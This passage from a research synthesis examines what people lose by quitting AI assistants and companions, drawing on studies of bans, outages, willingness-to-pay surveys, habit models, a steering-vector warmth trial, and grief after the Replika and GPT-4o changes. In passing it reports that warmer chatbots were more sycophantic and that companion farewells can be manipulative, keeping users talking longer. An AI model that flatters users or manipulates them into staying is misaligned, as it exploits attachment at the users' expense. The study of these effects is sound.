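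Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, examined only the first four working days of the ban and came to a different conclusion. Experienced developers did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs, but their overall output did not systematically change. Without ChatGPT, less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and the quality of their work rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky argue that novices had been losing time to faulty code they couldn't easily recognize.

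Bonabi and colleagues find that having ChatGPT increased novices' output the most, so the two teams disagree about more than the size of the effect. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Software takes weeks to plan, write and test, so the first few days of a ban mostly show how people finish work they had already begun. The longer period is more relevant to someone thinking of leaving an assistant for good.

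Neither result is a good guide to what people would lose by quitting today. ChatGPT was five months old, so few people could have come to depend on it for work. Developers could still use rival chatbots and GitHub's coding assistant, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that Italians quickly turned to software that disguised their location. People who can evade a ban in a few minutes lose less than they would by actually quitting.

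Recent outages involved much better AI, but lasted only hours at a time. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026 and compared it with the activity of automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of operators releasing a new program fell to 0.67 of its normal level. It was about as low two days later and rebounded on the third day. The outages evidently delayed new work, but programs already in operation kept trading as usual.

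Stock markets show a similar dependence. Lin Pengkai and co-authors found that trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025).

People can usually get through an outage by waiting or by opening a different assistant, though switching sometimes fails. Walker (2026) reported in *Widespread AI outage underway* that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the morning of 3 September 2026. Someone who abstains from AI has neither option, so the delays Wu measured would become a permanently slower pace.

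Workers may keep some of the gains from AI after they stop using it, however. Wu cites earlier research on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept up their faster pace when it went down. The junior developer in the Korean diary study, by contrast, described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug" and blamed his habit of copying code back and forth without fully understanding it. People who have learned from an assistant probably lose less by leaving it than those who have only delegated to it.

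### What people would accept to give up AI

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how much users would need to be paid to quit. In March 2026, the researchers asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one randomly chosen offer between $1 and $500, and the researchers used the pattern of acceptances to estimate the full range of payments users would require.

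The median was $11.48, meaning that about half of users would have given up AI for a month for roughly the price of lunch. The average was $124.50. The two figures are so far apart because a minority value AI very highly, and 12% turned down even $500. Counting each of those people at exactly $500, they account for

$$0.12 \times \$500 = \$60$$

of the average, or nearly half of it.

Valuations rose after July 2025, when the average was $98 and the median about $3. *What is generative AI worth?*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, tracks the same measure and reports that valuations then fell slightly between March and July 2026, although the number of users continued to grow.

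These prices make it possible to judge how selective the trial by Zhao and colleagues was. In the curve that Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted, the share of users who would accept *p* dollars is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (11.48/p)^{\beta}}$$

where β determines how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. An average of $124.50 implies that β is about 0.41. The trial's $40 a week comes to $173 a month, and at that price the formula gives

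$$\frac{1}{1 + (11.48/173)^{0.41}} \approx 0.75$$

So about a quarter of users would have refused. The share was presumably higher among the people the trial was recruiting. They all used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and frequency of use was the strongest predictor of a high price in the survey. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people and invited 1,250, but people could be left out for reasons other than refusal, such as preferring a different browser.

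The survey also suggests that people lose much less by quitting one AI product than by giving up AI altogether. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in the dollar value they placed on AI, and people who used several tools did not value it more than people who used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take the second result as a possible sign that the tools are close substitutes for the average user. If so, someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude loses little of the $124.50 in value that they would lose by giving up AI entirely.

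All these answers were hypothetical, so someone who said they would give up AI for $20 did not have to go a month without it. The average is conservative in one respect, because it counts everyone who refused $500 as if they would have accepted that amount.

### The price for someone who relies on AI at work

People whose work depends on AI put a far higher price on keeping it. In a survey of 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because it had to estimate salaries with an AI model and some respondents named a sum larger than their entire pay. Respondents may also overrate how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers overestimated its effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage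 points on average.

Applying the estimates to a hypothetical developer who earns $8,000 a month and could use AI for all of their work shows how much the price depends on the method.

| Basis for the price | One month without AI |
|---|---|
| Median user, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | $11 |
| Average user, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | $125 |
| Rate paid by Zhao and colleagues | $173 |
| Output lost during Italy's ban, Bonabi and colleagues (6.4% of pay) | $512 |
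| Extra hours needed if AI saves 18% of the time, METR's experiment | $1,760 |
| Median answer in METR's survey (29% of pay) | $2,320 |

The fifth row assumes that the developer makes up the whole difference. A task that takes 0.82 hours with AI takes a full hour without it, which is 22% longer, and 22% of $8,000 is about $1,760.

For this developer, the lower rows are more informative than the upper ones, since the median user in the national survey reported that AI supported only about 10% of their work. But the rows don't all measure a loss to the same person. A salaried employee whose output falls by 6.4% for a month usually still receives full pay, so the employer bears most of the loss, at least until someone notices the drop. A freelancer who charges by the job loses the money at once. METR suggests that future surveys also ask employers for their price and actually take AI away from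 some respondents for a month, which would make people think harder about their answers.

Abstaining would be a poor bargain, even at $500 a month, for someone whose assistant had only nudged them towards the wrong novel or overpriced headphones. A developer who noticed the nudge could sensibly keep using the assistant for code but stop asking it what to buy.

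## Does using a chatbot become a habit that is hard to break?

The price people ask for giving up an assistant partly reflects how useful it is. It may also reflect habit or attachment, which can bring people back after they have decided to leave. Either would make someone who decides to leave less likely to manage it, and especially less likely to stay away. The best measurements of habit come from studies of phones and social media, and there is evidence on attachment from a large chatbot trial.

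### Habit and temptation

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using a product today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means that a person uses it more than they would choose to in advance. People can have either without the other. Someone who runs every morning may have a strong habit and no wish to run less, while someone who overeats at a wedding has a self-control problem that evening but no habit.

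The economists represent habit as a stock of past use, which grows when a person uses the product and shrinks when they don't. They divide time into three-week periods and write

$$s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t)$$

where *s* is the habit stock, *x* is use during the period, and ρ is the share that survives into the next period. If ρ were zero, past use would have no influence on present use.

Temptation enters separately. When the moment comes, people act as though using the product were worth γ dollars an hour more than they thought beforehand. In the simplest version of the model, a person's use is

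$$x_t = \frac{\zeta s_t + \xi_t - p_t + \gamma}{-\eta}$$

Here ξ is the appeal of the product apart from habit, *p* is its price, and ζ is how strongly the habit stock adds to the product's appeal. The denominator, −η, is positive and measures how quickly extra time on the product loses its value. Temptation and habit reinforce each other, because giving in today adds to the habit stock and so raises use tomorrow.

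Both forces lead to heavy use, so counting someone's hours can't reveal which of them is at work.

### A bonus and a set of limits

To separate the two, Allcott and colleagues had about 2,000 American adults install an app that recorded their screen time between spring and summer 2020. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day in total. For three weeks, the researchers paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. They also gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps.

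The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day (39%) while it lasted, by 19 minutes a day in the following three weeks, and by 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that. The reductions after the bonus ended are evidence of habit. By then scrolling no longer cost people money and was as tempting as before, so without a habit they should have returned to their old use at once.

Setting a binding limit, one that actually stops phone use, is a sign of temptation, because someone who already uses their phone as much as they would choose in advance has no reason to set one. Nobody paid participants to set limits, yet 78% of those who had the tool still had binding limits in the final weeks. The tool reduced their use by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, although about half of that time went to other apps. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

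From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps. The experiment measured about half of that, as the limits cut use by about 24 minutes a day, or 16%, in the first three weeks. The rest comes from their model, in which lower use weakens the habit, which lowers use further, until use settles 48 minutes a day below where it started. If the model is right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly, so the 31% may be too high.

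Other features of the estimate could make it too low. Allcott and colleagues assumed that the limits removed all temptation, although many participants could postpone a limit when they reached it. Weighting the sample to resemble American adults also raises the figure. The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when people were spending more time on their phones, and its participants were the small minority who had responded to an advertisement.

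Participants also vary widely around the average. In the model, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 26% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Temptation would therefore be a small obstacle to leaving for the first group and a very large one for the second.

A user can know that a chatbot is habit-forming and still let the habit grow. In the bonus study, participants predicted almost exactly how the bonus would affect their use, including after it ended. Someone who understands the habit and wants the bonus has reason to cut down early, because that makes the paid weeks easier. But in the second half of the wait before payments began, the reduction in participants' use was only 12% of what the model predicts for someone who takes full account of habit.

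### How quickly a habit fades

The two after-effects of the bonus are enough to calculate ρ. The 12 minutes in the later period come partly from the original 56-minute reduction and partly from the 19-minute reduction that followed it. Allowing for both gives

$$\rho = \frac{12}{19} - \frac{19}{56} \approx 0.29$$

or 0.299 with unrounded figures. About 30% of a habit stock therefore survives three weeks without use.

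In the model, someone who uses these apps for 153 minutes a day spends about 75 of those minutes out of habit and would still spend the other 78 without it. The last column shows how much the remaining habit would add to their daily use if they stopped completely and then returned at that point.

| Time since quitting | Habit stock left | Extra use on returning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75 minutes |
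| 3 weeks | 30% | 22 minutes |
| 6 weeks | 9% | 7 minutes |
| 9 weeks | 3% | 2 minutes |

This is encouraging for anyone who can get through the first month or two. But a person who returns after three weeks starts at about 100 minutes a day and, because they are now rebuilding the stock, reaches 119 minutes in the next three-week period, 131 in the one after that, and eventually 153 again. A break weakens the habit but does not reduce the temptation, which in this model is as strong after nine weeks as on the first day.

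These numbers may not carry over to chatbots. In the ChatGPT trial described earlier, logged use did not clearly fall after a two-week break, which could mean that the habit is weaker or that the data were too imprecise to detect it. Allcott and colleagues also point out that what they call habit could include learning and connections with friends, both of which can fade with disuse. A chatbot's saved record of a user's projects and preferences would still be complete if the user came back after nine weeks.

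### Do people go through withdrawal?

Withdrawal means craving, distress or impaired functioning that appears when use stops and fades with time. It could lead someone to resume a habit that would have faded if they had held out. Researchers have looked for it by asking people to give up their phones or social media for a few days to two weeks.

If people go through withdrawal when they stop using a chatbot, a week should be long enough to see it. *Effects of a 7-Day Pornography Abstinence Period on Withdrawal-Related Symptoms* used seven days because withdrawal from most drugs begins and peaks within that time. In the earlier research it reviews, craving is the most common effect of abstaining from potentially addictive behaviors.

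The clearest sign of withdrawal comes from restricting access to the whole phone. *Smartphone Restriction and Its Effect on Subjective Withdrawal Related Scores* (Eide, Aarestad and colleagues, 2018) compared people whose phone access was restricted for 72 hours with people who used their phones as usual. According to *Problematic Smartphone Use Leads to Behavioral and Cognitive Self-Control Deficits*, the 127 participants filled in questionnaires three times a day, and the restricted group reported more withdrawal symptoms and more fear of missing out. But people also use their phones to find their way, pay for things and hear from a babysitter, so they can be anxious without them for good practical reasons.

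Giving up only social media has less consistent effects. In *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, participants reported their mood and urges several times a day before, during and after abstaining. Their mood changed in different ways, but their desire to use the sites did not increase, either in their own reports or in laboratory tests for desires that people might not report.

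The wider literature is also mixed. *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being* describes a review in which people who abstained were more satisfied with their lives and less stressed, but more bored and prone to craving. It cites one experiment in which well-being fell and loneliness rose, and others in which people became less depressed and less anxious.

If quitting social media were like quitting a drug, the heaviest users should find it hardest. *Fear of Missing Out, Mental Wellbeing, and Social Connectedness* divided people into four groups by how much they had used social media before a seven-day break. The groups did not differ significantly in how their fear of missing out, well-being or sense of connection changed. Participants still used their phones for a median of 2.5 hours a day during the break, down from 3.5, so they had plenty of other uses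 for them.

People in the bonus group of the *Digital Addiction* experiment, who cut down instead of stopping, showed no significant change in anxiety or depression. Their overall well-being rose by 0.09 SD, mainly because they could concentrate better, but this result is uncertain after correcting for the number of outcomes. Emotional state did not change significantly in the ChatGPT trial either.

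Most people can probably take a break from social media or a practical assistant without much distress. But the study averages leave out people who refused to take part because they dreaded the break, who are the most likely to have withdrawal symptoms.

### People who quit and come back

Accounts of relapse come mostly from people who sought out others with the same problem. The study of 318 Reddit posts by teenagers, mentioned in the first section, is one example. According to Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*, some of the teenagers had tried to stop using a companion and returned days or weeks later. Others felt sad, anxious or incomplete when they weren't talking to it.

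Researchers at the University of British Columbia found similar accounts in another collection of Reddit posts. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes users who could not stop thinking about a chatbot or became anxious when they tried to quit, and one who had chest pain when not chatting. Most of the posts concerned role-play, emotional attachment or endless rounds of questions and answers. The question-and-answer posts show that people can struggle to stop using a chatbot even when they don't regard it as a friend.

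These Reddit posts show that some people try to quit and fail, but they can't show how many, because people who delete Character.AI and never think of it again have no reason to post about it.

The bonus experiment gives a better idea of what usually happens after people temporarily cut back. About two-thirds of the reduction in phone use disappeared within three weeks of the last payment. But these people had never promised to quit, so returning to their phones wasn't a failure. To measure relapse properly, researchers would have to recruit chatbot users who already wanted to stop, record their use for several months, and ask those who returned whether they regretted it.

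### Four weeks with a friendlier or colder chatbot

Attachment could make a chatbot hard to leave even for someone who has no trouble controlling their screen time. The most informative test is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend and followed users for a month.

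Kirk and colleagues worked with Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose internal workings are open to researchers. The model represents text as long lists of numbers, and they found a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship, which includes joking, expressing emotion, claiming to have had experiences and showing interest in the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern, they created five versions of the model, from cold and formal (−1) to very warm (+1). Tests showed that users couldn't easily get these versions to change their manner, though they often could when the researchers had only given a model written instructions.

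In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either their own emotional lives or British politics, and to use a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the month. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and took another survey about a month later.

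The warmer the model, the more sycophantic it also was in tests, so some of the effects may come from agreement and flattery rather than warmth.

### Liking fell while sadness rose

Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an activity gives, and wanting, the drive to continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but wanting can persist after liking fades, as when a gambler keeps playing a machine that has stopped being fun.

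The appeal of the warmer models faded, as one might expect of a novelty. In the first conversation, people found them 11 points more engaging than the colder models on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had narrowed to four points, because people found the warmer models less engaging than at first and the colder ones more so. They never found the warmer models more helpful than the colder ones.

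The researchers measured wanting through separation distress, the sadness or anxiety people feel when they lose contact with someone or something they are attached to. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Participants with a warmer model scored six points higher on average. Scores also rose by about two points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Meanwhile, people felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on.

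The rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot for good. On the first three Fridays, "finished this week" had meant only a break until Monday. People may have become more attached over the month, or they may have been sadder only because the loss was now permanent. This ambiguity doesn't affect the comparison between warm and cold models, because everyone answered the same question on the same day.

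Most effects of warmth on attachment peaked at a moderate setting of 0.5 and were weaker at the warmest setting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, more than halfway from neutral to that peak. A company that keeps adjusting its assistant to what users prefer in a first conversation might therefore unintentionally reach the setting that makes the assistant hardest to stop using.

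People noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but its memory mattered less than its manner and had little effect on how much they liked it or how attached they became. A month may be too short for a shared history to build up, so this result is only weak evidence against the idea that users who have told a chatbot a great deal about themselves find it harder to switch.

### Saying goodbye to a server

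Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment through people's behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers were about to shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Many users of companion apps would take the chance to leave without a farewell.

In the four-week trial, 44% of participants said goodbye to the chatbot. They scored much higher on separation distress than those who left at once (66 versus 36 points), so the choice seems to partly reflect attachment.

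Politeness also explains some of the goodbyes. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one conversation, which implies that about 28% of people who had talked to the chatbot only once said goodbye. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials, so the extra weeks may not account for all of the difference.

Overall, users did not say goodbye significantly more often to warm models than to cold ones. They did so most often with moderately warm models, but also fairly often with the coldest one. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Some of them may have hoped for a kinder reply.

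### What the month did for people

People may have little reason to leave something they are attached to if it improves their lives. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month, and found no benefit from the warmer models. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 SD, and the data rule out an effect larger than about 0.05 SD in either direction. Social health was 0.04 SD better with the warmer models, which could easily be chance.

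People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm model, but this effect shrank over the month. Those who discussed their emotional lives ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics. Their emotional health was no worse than that of people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the emotional conversations may have been a missed opportunity more than a harm.

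Participants with a warmer model were more inclined to seek AI companionship, by six points out of 100. Discussing emotional matters added 7.5 points. A single conversation had no detectable effect of this kind a month later. A month of conversations therefore increased people's interest in AI companions without making them any healthier. That is bad for users, though only mildly so at five to ten minutes a day.

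### How many people became dependent?

To look for dependency in individuals, the researchers estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 45.2% |
| Down | Down | 18.1% |
| Up | Down | 13.8% |
| Down | Up | 23.0% |

They describe the last group as showing signs of dependency, because these people seemed to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

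The classification that put 23% of users in the dependency group depends only on the direction of change, so it doesn't show that a chatbot makes 23% of its users dependent. Someone whose liking fell from 70 to 69 while their Friday sadness rose from 5 to 8 could land in that group despite being barely sad. Each person also rated their sadness only four times, and the last rating came when they were losing the chatbot for good.

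Chance alone could also put many people in this group. Adding up the rows of the table, wanting rose for 68.2% of participants and liking fell for 41.1%. If the two had nothing to do with each other, the share with both would be

$$0.682 \times 0.411 \approx 0.28$$

or 28%. The actual share was lower, at 23.0%. Across the whole sample, then, liking and wanting tended to move together, and the size of the dependency group is not in itself a sign that they had come apart.

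The comparison between groups is more convincing because Kirk and colleagues assigned the models at random. For every 23 people who talked to a warmer model instead of a colder one, one extra person fell into the dependency group, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. Together with the reported odds, this implies a rise from about 21% to 25%, so most people in the group would have been there even with a cold, formal chatbot.

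Emotional conversations, compared with political ones, also added one case per 23 people. When the researchers compared emotional conversations with a warmer model against political conversations with a colder one, there was one extra case per 11 people. Kirk and colleagues say that the effect strengthens considerably when warmth and emotional topics coincide, but one in 11 is about what one gets by adding the two separate effects:

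$$\frac{1}{23} + \frac{1}{23} \approx \frac{1}{11.5}$$

The trial shows that a warmer manner makes this pattern somewhat more common, but it can't show that anyone would have struggled to stop. The researchers set the number of conversations, so participants had no chance to overuse the chatbot, neglect their work for it, or try to quit and fail.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, which assigned 981 people to different ways of using a chatbot, such as by text or with an engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. These assignments had no significant effect on emotional dependence or problematic use. The trial had fewer than half as many participants as the British one, so it was less able to detect effects as small as those the British trial found. It also varied the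 voice and the topic, which may matter less than whether the chatbot acts like a friend.

### Is it an addiction?

Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this addiction, partly because they use the word differently. Allcott and colleagues use it to mean a habit combined with a self-control problem, which can be mild. A clinician would usually also want evidence of serious harm to a person's life. The word also has legal consequences. Brookings (2026) notes that a March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.* held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive social media platforms.

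In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) object to the idea of ChatGPT addiction because there is too little evidence that users suffer harmful consequences or can no longer function normally. Heavy use alone does not show addiction, since a translator may spend eight hours a day with an assistant just to do their job.

Questionnaires on chatbot dependence often fail to distinguish people who rely on a chatbot for practical tasks from people whose use is a problem. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that many of these questionnaires adapt symptoms such as craving and withdrawal from other addictions and may confuse emotional dependence with practical reliance. For example, a translator who uses ChatGPT for work might well agree that they would feel anxious without it, especially the day before a deadline.

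People readily report symptoms of addiction when asked such questions about ordinary phone use. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, 41% of participants said that they often or always had at least one sign of relapse, withdrawal or conflict, which the researchers count among the more severe components of addiction. Few people would conclude that 41% of phone users are severely addicted. The researchers who studied the Reddit posts looked for the same components, so finding them does not settle whether the people who wrote the posts have a disorder.

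Researchers also don't agree on what they are measuring. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* reviews work that defines the problem variously as excessive attachment, a feeling of incompleteness without AI, or seeing a chatbot as essential to daily life. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, rates the evidence from 16 of 22 empirical studies as weaker and from the other six as moderate. Most of the research is based on questioning people only once, so it can't show whether chatbots make people dependent or dependent people use chatbots more.

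Those who favor the addiction label answer that new disorders always begin with cases that don't yet fit a diagnosis. The World Health Organization recognized gaming disorder in 2018, after a similar argument. People who want to stop but can't, and who are neglecting their studies or relationships, need help whatever the average user is like. A clinician who thinks the problem doesn't exist may miss it. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* argues that compulsive use of AI could share the main features of recognized addictions, including loss of control and continued use despite harm. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* takes the middle position that some reactions resemble withdrawal but do not amount to a diagnosis.

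The sceptics seem right that nobody has yet shown chatbot addiction to be a distinct disorder. But users can fail to quit without having a disorder. Someone with an ordinary self-control problem who deletes an app and reinstalls it two days later is then as exposed to manipulation as someone with a diagnosis.

### Or is it attachment?

Some researchers think companion users are better described as attached than addicted. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that these users show all four established signs of an attachment relationship. They try to stay close to the companion, are distressed by separation, turn to it for comfort, and draw confidence from it to do other things. In one survey he cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all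 their human relationships.

De Freitas concedes that the evidence is weakest for the fourth sign. That matters because, as *Human-AI attachment* explains, some scholars insist on the strict definition, which requires an attachment figure to provide both comfort and a secure base for exploring the world. Participants in the British trial also came to feel less understood, which fits poorly with a deepening bond, although they hadn't chosen their chatbot and most were not looking for a companion.

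Whether the problem is habit or attachment affects what would help someone leave. If it is habit, using a blocker and waiting a few weeks should help a lot. If it is attachment, blocking the app takes away a source of comfort, and the person may need another one first. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* suggests telling the cases apart by asking whether an equally capable system would do instead. It would for someone who relies only on what AI can do, but not for someone attached to one companion.

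De Freitas adds that a companion can make its user feel needed. Leaving then means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to be suffering. He predicts that manipulative farewells will keep people talking longer as their attachment grows. Researchers could test this by repeating his experiments with Jessie on people who had talked to it every day for a month.

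## What do people lose when an AI companion is taken away?

People who are deeply attached to an AI companion rarely volunteer to give it up, so trials that pay people to stop using one can't measure what these users would lose. But companies and regulators have repeatedly taken companions away from everyone at once, including people who would have turned down any payment.

Losing an AI companion can be more painful when the user didn't choose to leave. They may have no time to prepare, save old conversations or say goodbye, and they have a company to be angry with. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which users felt less loss when they knew in advance that an immersive AI interaction would end. The warning helped strongly attached users most.

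Choosing to leave a companion may be harder in other ways than losing one that no longer exists, because the user may feel guilty about abandoning a companion that seems to need them and then has to resist going back to it.

### When Replika turned cold

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users worldwide. About half of its users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Companions that used to return users' advances now replied "let's change the subject".

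*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 posts in Replika's Reddit communities from before and after the change.

| | Before (3,072 posts) | After (9,721 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
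| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38%. It did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the time of year and general annoyance with updates are unlikely to explain the increase.

Much of the negativity was grief, but not all of it. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad and found explicit sadness in 65. In 40, the writer was sad because the companion seemed to be gone altogether. Posts about refunds outnumbered posts about mental health by five to one. The number of posts per day quadrupled, so some of the change may come from different people posting rather than the same people feeling worse.

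A larger version of this research appeared in a journal in September 2026. *Chatbot attachment issues*, an article from Harvard's news service (Boles, 2026), reports that it covers 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after both the Replika update and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. The Replika share after the update matches the earlier paper's figure, but the share before it is about half what the earlier paper found. The rise for Replika is therefore 25 points in the larger version and 13 in the earlier paper.

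Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, roughly 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed" or "can't cope", which do not establish a diagnosis. De Freitas adds that, for both products, users who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to more often showed signs of poor mental health and longing for the old version.

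Replika's users still had access to their companions, but the companions now rebuffed them. That is closer to being rejected by a partner than to parting from one, and it probably hurts in ways that leaving voluntarily would not. It was also fairly brief, as the company restored the feature after seven weeks for everyone who had signed up before February.

### How much users expect to mourn

In the same paper, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that their companion no longer existed, and then to imagine the same of a pet and of their favorite app, brand, car, game character and voice assistant. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 75 for the pet, 64 for Replika and 47 for the brand. Replika scored higher than every other product.

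Users expected to be as disappointed by losing Replika as by losing their favorite app (75 points for each). They seem to have expected a loss that differed in kind as well as in size.

These were predictions, and people can overestimate how much they will miss something, as Facebook users may have done before their month away. The respondents were also enthusiasts whom the researchers recruited through Replika's official forums with the help of its chief executive. Nearly half regarded their companion as a partner.

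In one experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Their expected mourning averaged 51 points if the update made their companion cold and uninterested, compared with 8 if nothing changed. If the company also let them restore the old version, expected mourning fell to 39. Someone who quits by choice can usually go back too, which may soften the loss but also makes relapse easier.

In the other experiment, some of the 302 participants imagined an upgrade that let their companion talk to thousands of people and be in love with more than 600 of them. They agreed that the app had become more capable, yet they expected to mourn more than people whose companion stayed the same (40 points versus 14). They feared losing their place in a relationship, which an equally capable product would not necessarily restore.

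### GPT-4o disappears twice

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days after protests. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, records that the company retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. (This is a different Wu from the one who studied outages.)

The first removal of GPT-4o produced a protest under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

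Those posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of about four each. People who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag, so the percentages describe the protesters, not ChatGPT users in general.

The posts in Lai's sample give some indication of whether people grieve because of the loss itself or because it was forced on them. The Decoder reports that people who wrote more forcefully about losing their choice were more likely to demand rights, but no more likely to express grief. Between 13% and 17% of posts used the language of grief and attachment at every level of forcefulness. If this holds generally, being forced to leave mainly adds anger, and someone who left by choice would still grieve. But few posts used the strongest language, and nobody in the sample had left by choice.

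Another community discussed such losses before and during the same episode. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, studied 1,506 of the top-ranked posts in a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members, most of whose named companions ran on ChatGPT. Model updates and loss were the subject of 16.7% of posts. About 27% of the posts on that subject dealt with rupture and bereavement, which works out at

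$$0.27 \times 0.167 \approx 0.045$$

or 4.5% of all posts. Grief was thus a minority topic even here, though some members felt it intensely. One called the week without her companion "crushing" and its return one of the best days of her life. Another had applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for access to GPT-4o.

In the same forum, 25.4% of posts described a clear net benefit from the relationship and 3.0% described a net harm, so many of these people did not want to leave. Their distress shows what a contented user loses, but someone who has come to distrust a companion may lose less.

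When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Most people had evidently moved on, or had never cared which model they used. But the figure understates how many preferred GPT-4o, because after August only paying users could select it. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. Fortune (2026) reports that protesters flooded the live chat of a podcast during an appearance by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman said there that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept".

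### Apps that closed and a ban on minors

To find out whether such reactions are typical, Do and colleagues compiled 30 disruptions that occurred on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Eleven ended a service or removed a particular character or model. For example, the company behind Moxie, a companion robot, shut down after a funding round collapsed. Half of the 30 disruptions had a safety or regulatory reason.

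For 19 of these events, the researchers analyzed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before each one and the 14 days after. They used forums about movies, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to control for changes unrelated to companions. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal feelings and grief rose as soon as the disruptions began. Suicidal expression, loneliness, stress and depression rose more when a change removed or severely restricted what users needed to continue the relationship.

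This is better evidence than complaints from a single forum, but it probably exaggerates how upsetting the average change is. Unless users lost access completely, the researchers included an event only if there was a documented negative reaction to it. Updates that didn't bother users are therefore missing.

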